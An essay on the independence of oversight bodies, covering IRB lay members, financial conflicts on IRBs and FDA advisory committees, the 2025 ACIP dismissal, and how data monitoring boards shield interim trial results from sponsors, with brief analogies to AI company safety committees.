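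Who recruits members probably matters more. Department chairs at Northwestern University sometimes suggest new IRB members, according to the university's slides (Northwestern University, 2025). Chairs can reasonably suggest a cardiologist, but they are a poor source of members who will stand up to their department. An organisation that wants real outsiders could advertise the seats, bar recent employees and contractors, and let the existing outsiders choose from the applicants. None of these steps has been tested, but they address the weakness in Klitzman's examples, where insiders picked outsiders they already knew.

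Lay members' clearest request is for more training, which 78% of Sengupta and Lo's group wanted. According to slides from CARE-Q (2025), new members of Utah's community panel have individual sessions and then do a practice review in pairs, with an experienced reviewer as mentor. *Expert tips for retaining community members* (2014) reports that community members at Duke University watch several meetings before leading a review. Some training should come from outside the organisation, because a newcomer taught entirely by insiders may learn to avoid questions that insiders consider naive.

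Leading a review may not suit laypeople, even though lead reviewers do so much of the talking. Lidz and colleagues found laypeople less active when they had an assignment, and one lay member told the team that laypeople should be secondary reviewers. However, one of Klitzman's interviewees said his board preferred not to have doctors or scientists lead reviews, so community members sometimes did. A narrower job with some power may work better for laypeople. Another board in Klitzman's study postpones a decision if its community members find the consent form unclear. Gordon, quoted in Relias Media's *Nurture input from community members*, would go further. He says that if a community member asks why a procedure counts as low risk, somebody has to be able to explain, and he thinks a board should not approve a study whose plan leaves such questions unanswered. An outside expert needs this protection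 less and could lead a review from the start.

Terms have to be long enough for members to learn the work. BYU asks community members to serve for at least two years, with monthly meetings that take about five hours each including preparation, and pays them for their time (*IRB Members*). Northwestern appoints members for three years and renews them for as long as they wish. Unlimited renewal keeps experience on the board, but after ten years an outsider may be as much an insider as anyone else. A single term of about five years would avoid that, along with the pressure to please whoever decides on renewal. The terms would need to be staggered so that the outsiders don't all leave at once.

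## Handling members' financial ties: disclose, withdraw or exclude

A committee member from outside an organisation can still have money at stake in the committee's decisions. For example, a professor with no ties to the hospital whose trial she reviews may own shares in the company that makes the drug. The committee can let her take part if she discloses the shares, ask her to withdraw from that decision (recusal), or exclude anyone with such ties from membership. Disclosure lets the committee keep her expertise, but she still votes on a drug in which she has a financial interest. If the committee excludes her, it loses her expertise on every trial, including trials of drugs in which she has no financial interest.

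### What IRB members say about their ties

Most of what we know about IRB members' financial ties comes from two national surveys by Eric Campbell's group at Massachusetts General Hospital. The first, *Financial Relationships Between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry* (Campbell et al., 2006), surveyed a random sample of 893 members at 100 academic institutions, and 67.2% replied. In the previous year, 36% of members had at least one financial relationship with industry, such as consulting, royalties or paid speaking.

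A member's tie becomes a conflict only when the board reviews a relevant study. Seventy-eight respondents (15.1%) said their board had reviewed at least one study that year from a company they had a relationship with, or from one of its competitors. Of those 78, 45 (57.7%) always told an IRB official about the relationship and 18 (23.1%) never did. The other 15 disclosed it sometimes or rarely.

Sixty-two of the 78 members with a conflict were voting members. Forty of them (64.5%) never voted on the studies in question, 12 (19.4%) always did, and ten did sometimes or rarely. So 22 people apparently broke the federal rule against taking part in such reviews. They were about a third of the 62, but only about 4% of everyone who answered the question.

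The group repeated the survey in 2014. *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues, 2015) compares 439 replies from 2005 with 493 from 2014, according to the journal's press release, *Study suggests progress in reporting, management of IRB conflicts of interest* (2015). The figures for leaving the room come from Medical Xpress' *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015).

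| What members reported | 2005 | 2014 | Percentage of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a financial tie to industry | 37.2% | 32.1% | All respondents |
| Felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study they thought was not ready | 18.6% | 10.0% | All respondents |
| Thought another member had not properly disclosed a tie | 10.8% | 6.7% | All respondents |
| Always disclosed their own tie | 54.9% | 80.0% | Members with a conflict |
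| Always left the room during the discussion | 38% | 68% | Members with a conflict |
| Voted despite the conflict | 35.2% | 24.9% | Members with a conflict |

The last three rows describe very few people. Judging by the margins of error for disclosure, about 60 members had a conflict in 2005 and about 43 in 2014. The drop in improper voting from 35.2% to 24.9% was not statistically significant, but with so few people, the survey could easily have missed a real improvement.

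Later articles often omit the denominators. *More Transparency in IRB-Industry Ties* (Grens, 2015) reported that one in five IRB members don't always disclose their relationships, but that figure covers only members with a conflict. *IRBs have improved polices regarding COIs, but some problems remain* (2015), a trade article, reported that about one in four members surveyed had recently voted in breach of federal guidelines. The true number was probably about 11 people, or 2% of respondents.

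Some of these breaches may have innocent causes. Campbell suggested in the same article that members may not know the rules, or may vote because the board would otherwise lack a quorum. In 2014, 32% of respondents did not know whether their IRB had a conflict policy. The rules can also be unclear. For example, a member who consults for a company's heart division may not know whether she has a conflict when its obstetrics division sponsors a study. Campbell said universities generally think she should disclose the consulting work. A board can fix problems like these easily by writing down its definition of a conflict and appointing enough members to keep a quorum when a few withdraw.

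The pressure in the table's second row came from members' own institutions and departments, so recusing members with company ties will not relieve it.

Members also saw bias against industry. In 2014, 14% of members surveyed said colleagues had shown an anti-industry bias when presenting studies, and 8% said they had shown a pro-industry one, according to Medical Xpress. A board without industry ties might therefore not be neutral, although some of what members called anti-industry bias may have been reasonable suspicion.

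These survey answers cover members' ties and conduct, but they don't show how the 22 members voted or whether the studies they voted on were worse than others. In 2005, 85.5% of respondents said they had never thought a colleague's industry ties affected a decision inappropriately. That is only mildly reassuring, because Klitzman concluded from his interviews that IRBs may be poor at identifying their own members' conflicts.

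### Whether ties change votes

Better evidence comes from the advisory committees of outside experts that the FDA consults before it decides on new drugs. Their meetings are public, and the transcripts record the votes and the financial ties that officials announce at the start, so researchers can check whether members with ties vote differently.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. They worked with Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure of members' interests. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but participants were recused in only about 1% of appearances.

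The team then recalculated the results of 76 meetings that had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a product, leaving out the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight, and stayed the same at four. The majority's verdict did not change at any meeting.

The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because removing anyone from a committee that supports a drug tends to reduce the margin. If all 12 members vote for approval and three of them have ties, removing those three cuts the margin from 12 votes to nine, even though they voted the same way as their colleagues. The absence of reversals in 43 meetings is also inconclusive, because the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

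Comparing individual members at the same meeting is more useful. Members with any conflict were 10% more likely than colleagues without one to vote for the drug. Lurie and colleagues mistakenly described this as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug, but the figure applies to an individual member's vote.

The effect came from members with ties to the sponsor's competitors. They were 20% more likely to support the drug, although approval might hurt the company that paid them. Perhaps experts who work with any drug company tend to be friendlier to the whole industry. Ties to the sponsor itself showed no clear effect, but the test for one could use only 11 meetings.

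*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a much larger study, found a different pattern in 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. If a member with no ties had a 70% chance of supporting the sponsor, this would raise the chance to about 78%. Members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor had almost five times the odds, which would raise the same 70% to about 92%.

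Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no clear bias. Their odds were 1.16 times those of untied members, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One explanation is that a consultant with several clients can risk annoying one of them. But these members may still have a bias too small for the study to detect, so it would be risky to advise a committee member with one client to take on a second.

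*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), The Milbank Quarterly's press release on the study, reports that members who owned part of the sponsor or were its paid speakers also tended to vote more favourably if they had no ties to competitors. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors tended to vote less favourably. When a study tests many kinds of tie, some will show large effects by chance, so the fivefold figure for advisory boards is probably too high. The general finding about exclusive ties is more believable.

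Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, found no association between ties and votes on the FDA's committee for gastrointestinal drugs. Their sample was much smaller, with 476 votes at 34 meetings. Members with a conflict cast 74 of those votes, and 33 of the 74 involved a tie to the sponsor. The estimated odds for members with sponsor ties were 1.18 times those of other members, with a margin of error from 0.56 to 2.39. Pham-Kanter's estimate of 1.49 is within that range, so the two results are compatible.

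Khan and colleagues suggested that tighter rules may have reduced industry's influence on votes. The rules may well have reduced the number of financial ties, which fell sharply after 2005. But no committee member had ties to a sponsor from 2006 onwards, so the study can't show whether members with such ties vote differently under the newer rules.

How researchers define a conflict can reverse the result. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, by James Cooper and a co-author (2019), found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their financial ties did. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*,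 also found the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings, among whom those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying in a drug's favour.

It is hard to isolate the effect of money in this evidence because companies choose whom to pay. A company looking for advisers will probably approach experts who already like its drug, and they might have voted for it without the fee. This matters less to someone designing a committee than to a scientist, because the committee has a member who is likely to take the company's side whether the company changed the expert's mind or hired a supporter.

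### When biased votes change the result

Members can be biased without affecting what the committee decides. Suppose that 12 people vote on a drug, and three of them have ties to its maker and vote for approval whatever the evidence.

| How the other nine vote (for–against) | Result with all 12 voting | Result without the three |
|---|---|---|
| 7–2 | 10–2, approve | 7–2, approve |
| 5–4 | 8–4, approve | 5–4, approve |
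| 4–5 | 7–5, approve | 4–5, reject |
| 2–7 | 5–7, reject | 2–7, reject |

The three votes are equally biased in every row, but removing them changes the verdict only when the other nine members narrowly oppose the drug. The verdict reverses only if the members with financial ties cast more votes for the drug than against it, by a margin larger than the whole committee's. In Lurie's voting analysis, 34 of the 76 meetings were unanimous, so it's not surprising that the team found no reversals.

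Excluding members with financial ties would have reversed two of an FDA panel's votes in February 2005, when it considered three painkillers that raised the risk of heart disease. *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?*, a CBS News summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that ten of the panel's 32 members had recently consulted for the drugs' makers or for another company developing a similar drug. The panel voted 17–15 to let Vioxx return to the market and 17–13 to keep Bextra there. The ten members with ties voted 9–1 for each drug. Without their votes, Vioxx would have lost 14–8 and Bextra 12–8. The third drug, Celebrex, won 31–1 and would have passed anyway.

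This doesn't prove that consulting fees saved the two drugs, since the ten members might have held the same views without them. But the Vioxx result would have been reversed if two people had changed sides. The other panel members also had no chance to discount their colleagues' opinions, because an FDA official had read a statement before the meeting clearing members of conflicts, on the grounds that the agenda concerned "issues of broad applicability".

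Another weakness of recounting votes is that it assumes the members with ties did not influence anyone else's vote. A respected cardiologist who argues well for a drug may win over three colleagues, and removing only the cardiologist's vote would miss that. Lurie and colleagues checked for this influence and found no relationship between a committee's share of conflicted members and how favourable its verdict was. Their sample was small, though, and the risk of such influence is another reason for recused members to leave before the discussion.

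### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Disclosure is the mildest remedy, and it assumes that people can allow for a bias they know about. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed how much money was in jars of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could study the jars up close, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

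Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and those paid for high guesses suggested about $20. When the guessers knew that their advisers were paid for high guesses, the advisers suggested about $24. The guessers discounted this advice, but too little to cancel the extra exaggeration. Disclosure raised their average guess from about $17 to about $18, which benefited the advisers. It also increased the guessers' errors, although it was meant to protect them.

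In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found two reasons for the exaggeration. Some advisers inflated their advice because they expected others to discount it. Disclosure also seemed to make advisers feel morally free to give biased advice, since the other person had been warned. The experiments suggested a partial remedy, since people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. This is encouraging for committees, where members with ties usually speak alongside members without them.

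Later work shows that disclosure can also reduce bias. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, apparently so they could say they had none. A disclosure rule may therefore do more good before a committee meets, by discouraging members from taking consulting work, than at the meeting itself.

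Experts may not respond to disclosures at all. In *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues report a randomised trial of almost 1,500 manuscripts at the journal Annals of Emergency Medicine. Only some reviewers received the authors' conflict statements, and the statements made no noticeable difference to how reviewers rated the manuscripts. The reviewers may have judged correctly that the ties didn't affect the work, or they may not have known how to use the information.

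Guessing the coins in a jar is a poor model of a safety review because the advisers were strangers who would never meet the guessers again, while committee members have reputations and argue with each other for years. The journal trial is closer to committee work, but its reviewers worked alone. Together, these experiments show that a committee should not rely on disclosure to correct a biased vote. Disclosure is still useful, because without it nobody could decide who should withdraw, and researchers could not have studied the FDA's committees.

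### Recusal and its exceptions

The FDA now combines all three remedies. Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form, which staff check for financial conflicts and for relationships that might make a member appear partial. If staff find a problem, the agency can recuse the member, or let the member take part because it needs the expertise or considers the interest too small to matter. An exception for a financial conflict is called a waiver, and the FDA must publish it with its reasons.

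GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) counted recusals and waivers on committees that review opioids. Over 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent 496 invitations to members. Members were recused 15 times, and the agency granted one financial waiver and seven times allowed members with an apparent conflict to take part. The waiver went to someone with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, less than 5% of that person's investments excluding property. Recusals amounted to about 3% of invitations, which doesn't seem a large loss, although the figure leaves out experts whom the FDA never invited because of their ties.

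Exclusion can do more harm, because a committee may lose expertise it needs. Lurie and colleagues noted that one FDA meeting on the heart risks of a diabetes drug had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Cooper and the same co-author also studied what happened after Congress effectively barred members with conflicts. Members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose, presumably the opposite of what Congress wanted. Other things, such as the drugs under review, may have changed at the same time, but less expert members may also find it harder to challenge a company's presentation.

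But committees don't always have to choose between expertise and independence. Seven of the 16 committees in Lurie's study kept conflicts to 20% of appearances or less, so a determined organiser can often find qualified people without ties. This is harder in a small field where most experts have worked for the same few companies.

Partial limits on a member's participation can also be useful. According to *The National Immunization Technical Advisory Group in Israel*, a member of Israel's vaccine advisory committee who runs a trial of a vaccine may present data on it, but may not join the discussion or vote. On other vaccines from the same manufacturer, that member may join the discussion but not vote. The committee can draw on the member's knowledge in both cases, but in the second it accepts the risk that the member will sway the others.

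| Remedy | What it does well | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Keeps the member's expertise, lets others check for bias, and may discourage new ties | The member still argues and votes, perhaps with less restraint |
| Recusal from the vote only | Removes a vote that could decide a close case | The member can still persuade others |
| Recusal from discussion and vote | Removes both kinds of influence after the member has answered questions | May leave the committee short of experts or without a quorum |
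| Exclusion from membership | Prevents repeated conflicts and protects public trust | Loses the member's expertise on every subject, not only the one in conflict |

In an editorial on the first IRB survey, Elizabeth Nabel, then director of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, wrote that relationships "must be managed, not prohibited", as quoted in Patient Care Online's *Many Clinical Trial Overseers Have Conflicts of Interest*. That seems right for ties that affect only a few decisions, but a member who owns shares in the one company that a committee oversees has a conflict at every meeting. Recusing that person each time would leave the seat empty, so it makes more sense to choose someone else. On an AI company's safety committee, this would apply to an outside member who owns stock in the company. An outsider who once consulted for a rival could usually stay and withdraw from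 the occasional decision that affects the rival.

These remedies work only on ties that somebody has asked about. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the FDA committee members who are meant to speak for patients and the public. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of the meetings, the group had money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The study did not examine whether these ties affected the representatives' votes.

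The FDA's disclosure form covers such relationships in a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't explicitly mention organisations. Many representatives may have thought the section didn't apply to them. A better form would ask who funds each organisation in which the member has a role, and would also cover the conflicts that non-scientists can have.

### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

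An organisation can also use conflicts of interest to justify removing a committee it wants to replace. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. In *HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines*, published that day in the Wall Street Journal, he wrote that persistent conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp. He named eight new members two days later.

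Kennedy's evidence was mostly old. He cited members' ties to companies developing rotavirus vaccines in the 1990s, and a 2009 inspector general's report that found omissions in 97% of disclosure forms. The report covered 2007 forms from members of CDC advisory committees in general. An omission may be a hidden conflict or just a missing date.

However, Genevieve Kanter, who also wrote the large FDA voting study, and her colleagues found in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (2025) that the share of ACIP members with a declared conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The paper appeared two months after the dismissals. On a committee of 17, 5% is less than one person at an average meeting. The true rate could be higher, since some members may not have declared their conflicts. Even so, recusal could have dealt with the known cases without removing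 anyone.

*History and Evolution of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, which covers the committee's first 50 years, describes rigorous screening of members for conflicts. Kennedy could have tightened that screening or ordered a new check of each member's finances. His department also justified the dismissals by saying that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028, a reason unrelated to whether the existing members had conflicts.

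Public trust is a fair concern, and a low rate of declared conflicts does not guarantee it. But dismissing everyone treats members with no known tie the same as members with one. Although the secretary acted in the name of independence of money, the dismissals also reduced independence of appointment, because the new members have seen that the official who appointed them can remove the whole committee at once.

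Members of the FDA's committees could be treated the same way, because the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can remove them. The agency has also made it hard to check whether it applies its conflict rules evenly. GAO found that in 2019 the agency withdrew its published method for judging members' financial conflicts and had not replaced it by March 2026.

An AI company's chief executive could use the same approach against a safety committee that had become inconvenient. Many people qualified to serve have consulted for an AI company, held shares in one or accepted research money from one, so a search for ties would probably find some. A conflict rule is harder to abuse if the company publishes it before anyone joins and if it requires a separate written finding about each member. The rule should also call for recusal wherever recusal is enough, and leave any decision to remove a member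 to someone whose plans the committee does not review.

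## Controlling the evidence: how trial monitoring boards keep sponsors at a distance

A committee whose members have no financial ties to the organisation they oversee can still make bad decisions if that organisation controls what they see. Drug trials address this problem in an unusual way, by giving the data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) interim results that the company paying for the trial does not see.

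The company still has plenty of influence because it usually appoints and pays the members. FDA therefore calls independence a continuum in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) and accepts that boards are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent". Most of a DSMB's procedures are meant to keep the company's influence away from the data.

### Setting up the board

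The FDA advises sponsors not to choose board members from among the doctors who are enrolling patients in the trial. A doctor who knew that the drug seemed to be failing might start recruiting different patients, which would distort the results.

FDA also warns against appointing people with strong views on the treatment. At a 2015 meeting held by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership of regulators, companies, universities and patient groups, some participants argued that such views can distort judgement more than money does (CTTI, *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting*, 2015). Others thought that a professional opinion becomes a conflict only if it makes someone less interested in judging the trial fairly. The narrower definition is more practical, since most experts on a disease have an opinion about how to treat it.

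The board and the sponsor then agree on a charter, ideally before the first patient joins. It covers who may attend which meetings, what data the board will see and how it will reach its recommendations. The sponsor often writes the first draft. Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues (2017), in *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative*, favour a short charter without legal language, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen in a trial.

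CTTI (2025) recommends that boards be free to call extra meetings and request extra analyses without telling the sponsor. If the sponsor had to approve each request, it would learn that the board was worried, and perhaps about what.

*Data Monitoring Committees* (Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets, 2018) criticizes companies for often offering board members the same contract they would give any outside supplier. It favors an "independent scientist" agreement, which makes clear that members are there to protect patients and the trial rather than to help develop a product. *Responsibilities of Data Monitoring Committees* (Bierer, Li and colleagues, 2016) warns that members may be personally liable for the board's recommendations and calls for companies to cover their legal costs. A company could, for example, pay for a separate lawyer so that members don't have to depend on the company's own lawyers.

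### Who sees the results

During the trial, a data centre collects and checks patients' records, then passes them to a separate statistical group, which knows who is getting the drug. The group prepares a report in two parts. The open part contains pooled information, such as how many patients have joined or dropped out. The closed part compares deaths, side effects and benefits between the treatment groups.

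The sponsor's representatives can attend the open session, where they explain practical problems and pass on news from other trials. They then leave, and only the board members and the statistician who prepared the report stay for the closed session. If a sponsor insists on sending someone to that session too, the FDA recommends giving the members the option of another session alone.

In many trials, the main statistician has prepared the report, and FDA says this has mostly worked well. But if the sponsor is thinking of changing the trial, for example by choosing a different main outcome, the statistician would be the only person in the discussion who knew which choice would favour the drug. Even a facial expression could give that away. FDA therefore sees advantages in using an outside statistician who has no part in managing the trial, though it admits that outsiders may feel some of the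 same pressure because the sponsor pays them too.

A sponsor could also restrict the board through the statistical group's contract. If the contract covered only a fixed list of tables, the board could not investigate something odd without asking the sponsor to pay for more work. Calis and colleagues call such limits unacceptable.

The sponsor also benefits from not seeing the results. Suppose another company's trial suggests that a similar drug is dangerous for people over 75, and the sponsor wants to stop enrolling them. It can make the change without arousing suspicion if it hasn't seen its own results, but if it has, nobody can tell whether it is protecting older patients or removing a group in which its drug was doing badly.

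Even pooled results can reveal too much about how well a new drug is working. Fleming and colleagues give the example of a cancer trial in which about 15% of patients on the standard treatment are expected to survive for two years. If 25% of all patients in the trial survive that long, and the two groups are the same size, the figure for the new drug is probably about 35%. Fleming and colleagues would show pooled results only to people who need them to do their jobs.

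Some sponsors have also wanted to label the groups A and B without telling the board which is taking the drug, to make its members more objective. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs for irregular heartbeats, the board worked with such labels until one group had 33 sudden deaths and the other had nine. When the members learned that the group with 33 deaths was taking the drugs, they promptly recommended stopping. Fleming and colleagues think the labels may have delayed that decision. Members need to know which group is which because a gap in deaths large enough to justify stopping a harmful drug may be too small to prove that a drug saves lives.

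### Agreeing in advance when to stop

A board that checks the results repeatedly has more chances to mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose a drug has no effect on deaths. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time, so a single test at the end has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the board runs the same test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) expected if each test used only new data, because each test also includes all the earlier deaths.

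The usual remedy is to demand much stronger evidence at the early looks. One popular version is the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which Peter O'Brien and the same Thomas Fleming published in 1979.

To see how it works, take a trial with two groups of equal size, in which *a* patients have died in one group and *b* in the other. A simple test statistic is

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

An ordinary 5% test calls the difference significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at look number *k* is instead

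2.04 × √(5/k)

This gives thresholds of 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, which bring the overall chance of a false positive back to 5%. The table applies both rules to an invented trial that will end after 200 deaths, with an analysis after every 40.

| Deaths so far | Gap needed if the board uses the 5% test every time | Chance of a false positive by this look, using that test | Gap needed under O'Brien–Fleming | Chance of so extreme a result at this look, at the O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
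|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 5% | 30 | 0.0005% |
| 80 | 18 | 8% | 30 | 0.13% |
| 120 | 22 | 11% | 30 | 0.8% |
| 160 | 26 | 13% | 30 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 28 | 14% | 30 | 4.1% |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires the same gap in deaths at every look. At look *k* there have been 40*k* deaths, so the gap must be at least 2.04 × √(5/*k*) × √(40*k*), which simplifies to 2.04 × √200, or about 28.8. The total number of deaths is even, so the gap must be too, and the threshold rounds up to 30. At the first look, the 40 deaths would have to split 35 to 5, which would almost never happen by chance. At the last look, 115 to 85 is enough. The early looks raise this final threshold only slightly, since a single test at the end would have required 114 to 86.

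Agreeing on the stopping boundary before anyone has seen results limits what the sponsor can demand later. A company short of money may want to stop early and announce a success, but it has already accepted that a split of 27 to 13 is not strong enough evidence to do so. The boundary also restrains the board, whose members might otherwise find a weak result convincing because they hope the drug works. An AI company applies the same idea when it sets danger thresholds before testing a model.

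The board has more freedom to continue a trial than to stop it early for benefit. FDA allows it to recommend continuing even after results cross the boundary, for example because new side effects make the overall benefit uncertain. If the board stops a trial for benefit before the results reach the boundary, the 5% guarantee no longer holds and the result may be hard to interpret.

Boards usually need less proof to stop a trial because of harm. They also have to watch for harms that nobody predicted, which may have no agreed threshold. With dozens of possible side effects, a few will look more common in one group by chance, so members have to use their judgement.

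### The recommendation and the sponsor's decision

After most meetings the board recommends that the trial continue unchanged, often in a single sentence that reveals nothing more. Calis and colleagues advise members to seek consensus rather than vote. They also want recommendations to go to senior people who can act on them, not to the team running the trial, which has more reason to want it to continue.

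Before acting on a recommendation, the sponsor may have a few of its own statisticians repeat the analysis, which is reasonable because boards often work with data that nobody has fully checked. Bierer and colleagues think sponsors should very rarely reject a recommendation. If a sponsor does and the two sides still can't agree, board members can resign. Their resignation may embarrass the sponsor, but they must keep their discussions confidential, so they can't tell patients what the board was worried about.

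At the 2015 meeting, some attendees worried that a sponsor could ignore its board without regulators finding out. Others feared that boards able to contact regulators directly might do so before the sponsor could reply. CTTI now recommends that the sponsor keep the final decision but send regulators and IRBs its reasons, together with the board's written advice. An IRB can then suspend the study at its own institution, so the board's advice can lead to a binding decision by somebody else. This still depends on the sponsor sending the documents. A charter could fix this by letting the board send its own copy if the dispute lasts longer than, say, two weeks.

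Disputes can also arise after a trial, if board members think the company is misrepresenting the results in public. Their contracts usually forbid them to speak out, and they could be sued if they did. Fleming and colleagues suggest using an impartial mediator, perhaps chosen by a scientific academy, a professional society or the drug industry's trade association. The trade association would be a poor choice, because its members are the companies whose claims are in dispute.

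### Contrave: early results that got out

The LIGHT trial tested whether Contrave, a weight-loss drug that combines naltrexone and bupropion, was safe for the heart by counting heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among about 9,000 overweight people. The FDA was willing to consider approving the drug if the first quarter of the data ruled out a doubling of the risk. The trial would then continue, with its results still secret, until 378 of these events had occurred, which would be enough to test for a 40% increase.

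| Events in the LIGHT trial | Contrave | Placebo | Risk on Contrave relative to placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the trial | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| Second quarter | 55 | 43 | 1.29 |
| Whole trial, which ended early | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

The first results looked excellent. According to Fleming and colleagues, the board recommended showing them only to regulators and a small group at the company, Orexigen. The FDA approved the drug but was concerned to hear that more than 100 people, including the company's directors, had seen the results.

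Sixteen months after its first review, the board looked at the second quarter of the data, in which patients on Contrave had done worse than those on placebo. It recommended that the trial continue and the results stay confidential. That same day, Orexigen published the favourable first-quarter results in a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing about a patent claiming that the drug improved cardiovascular outcomes. The steering committee that managed the trial then recommended ending it, and the company agreed.

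By the end, Contrave's advantage had almost disappeared. When deaths from all causes were included, the drug group had 156 events and the placebo group 151. The trial had reached only 64% of its planned events, and the FDA and the trial's researchers concluded that the company would have to run a new one.

Orexigen gave the early results much more weight than a stopping boundary would have allowed. The first-quarter split of 59 events to 35 gives a z of about 2.5, which is significant at the 5% level. With four looks planned, an O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have required a z of about 4.0, or a gap of 40 events instead of 24. The advantage had also shrunk before Orexigen published anything, so the publicity can't explain the decline.

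The board seems to have handled the data well, and nothing in this account suggests that its members were too close to the company. The leak came from the arrangement for early approval, which required some people at Orexigen to see the results. The board had no power to stop the company from sharing or publishing those results.

### Vioxx: a harm without an agreed threshold

The VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx's maker, Merck, wanted to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds, and the trial did show this. But the DSMB also saw more heart problems among the patients taking Vioxx.

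*What Have We Learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), by Harlan Krumholz and colleagues, draws on documents from lawsuits against Merck. Some of these researchers had advised people suing the company. The paper reports that by December 1999, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious cardiovascular problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The board let the trial continue and asked for a plan to analyse these cases.

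That decision was harder to make than it looks now, because naproxen might have been protecting the heart, and without a placebo group the trial couldn't show whether it was. But 79 to 41 is a gap of 38 in 120 events, and in the invented trial above, a gap of 30 at that point would have been enough to stop. The comparison is rough, because a board that watches many side effects will see some large gaps by chance, but this one was unlikely to be due to chance.

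Because the plan for heart problems came so late, Merck had a say in it after the trouble was already visible. The plan set the cutoff date for counting heart problems about a month before the one for stomach problems. Three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks after the earlier cutoff, and the main published report left them out. Agreeing on a plan from the start would have prevented arguments over the date, even if nobody could have set the right threshold for stopping the trial.

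The board's chair also had financial ties to Merck. His family owned about $70,000 of its stock, and he received a consulting contract from the company about two weeks before the trial ended. The contract came after the December decision, so it could have affected him then only if he was expecting it. Neither tie proves that he judged the data unfairly, and he did not decide alone. But a chair leads the discussion and often speaks for the board to the sponsor, so a conflict of interest is most serious in that position. The FDA later advised against such ties in its 2006 guidance.

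### What surveys and published trials show

British researchers studied these boards in the early 2000s in DAMOCLES, a project commissioned by the National Health Service's research programme. They reported "near unanimity" that interim results and boards' discussions should be confidential, and published a model charter in *The Lancet* in 2005. Expert agreement doesn't prove that secrecy works, although the LIGHT trial is a good argument for it.

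In late 2014, CTTI ran an online survey about how boards worked in practice. It received answers from 76 board members, 52 people who organise boards and 15 people from statistical groups, according to slides from CTTI (2015). People could forward the invitation, and CTTI doesn't know how many saw it, so the results may not be typical.

Sponsors are heavily involved in recruitment. Of 72 members who answered the question, 74% said a sponsor had contacted them about joining a board, and 40% said an organisation managing the trial had done so (members could give more than one answer). Organisers often looked for people who had served on boards before. This makes sense, but it gives members who want more of this work a reason not to become known as difficult. A member in one of CTTI's focus groups objected to choosing people just because "you know someone and they like you".

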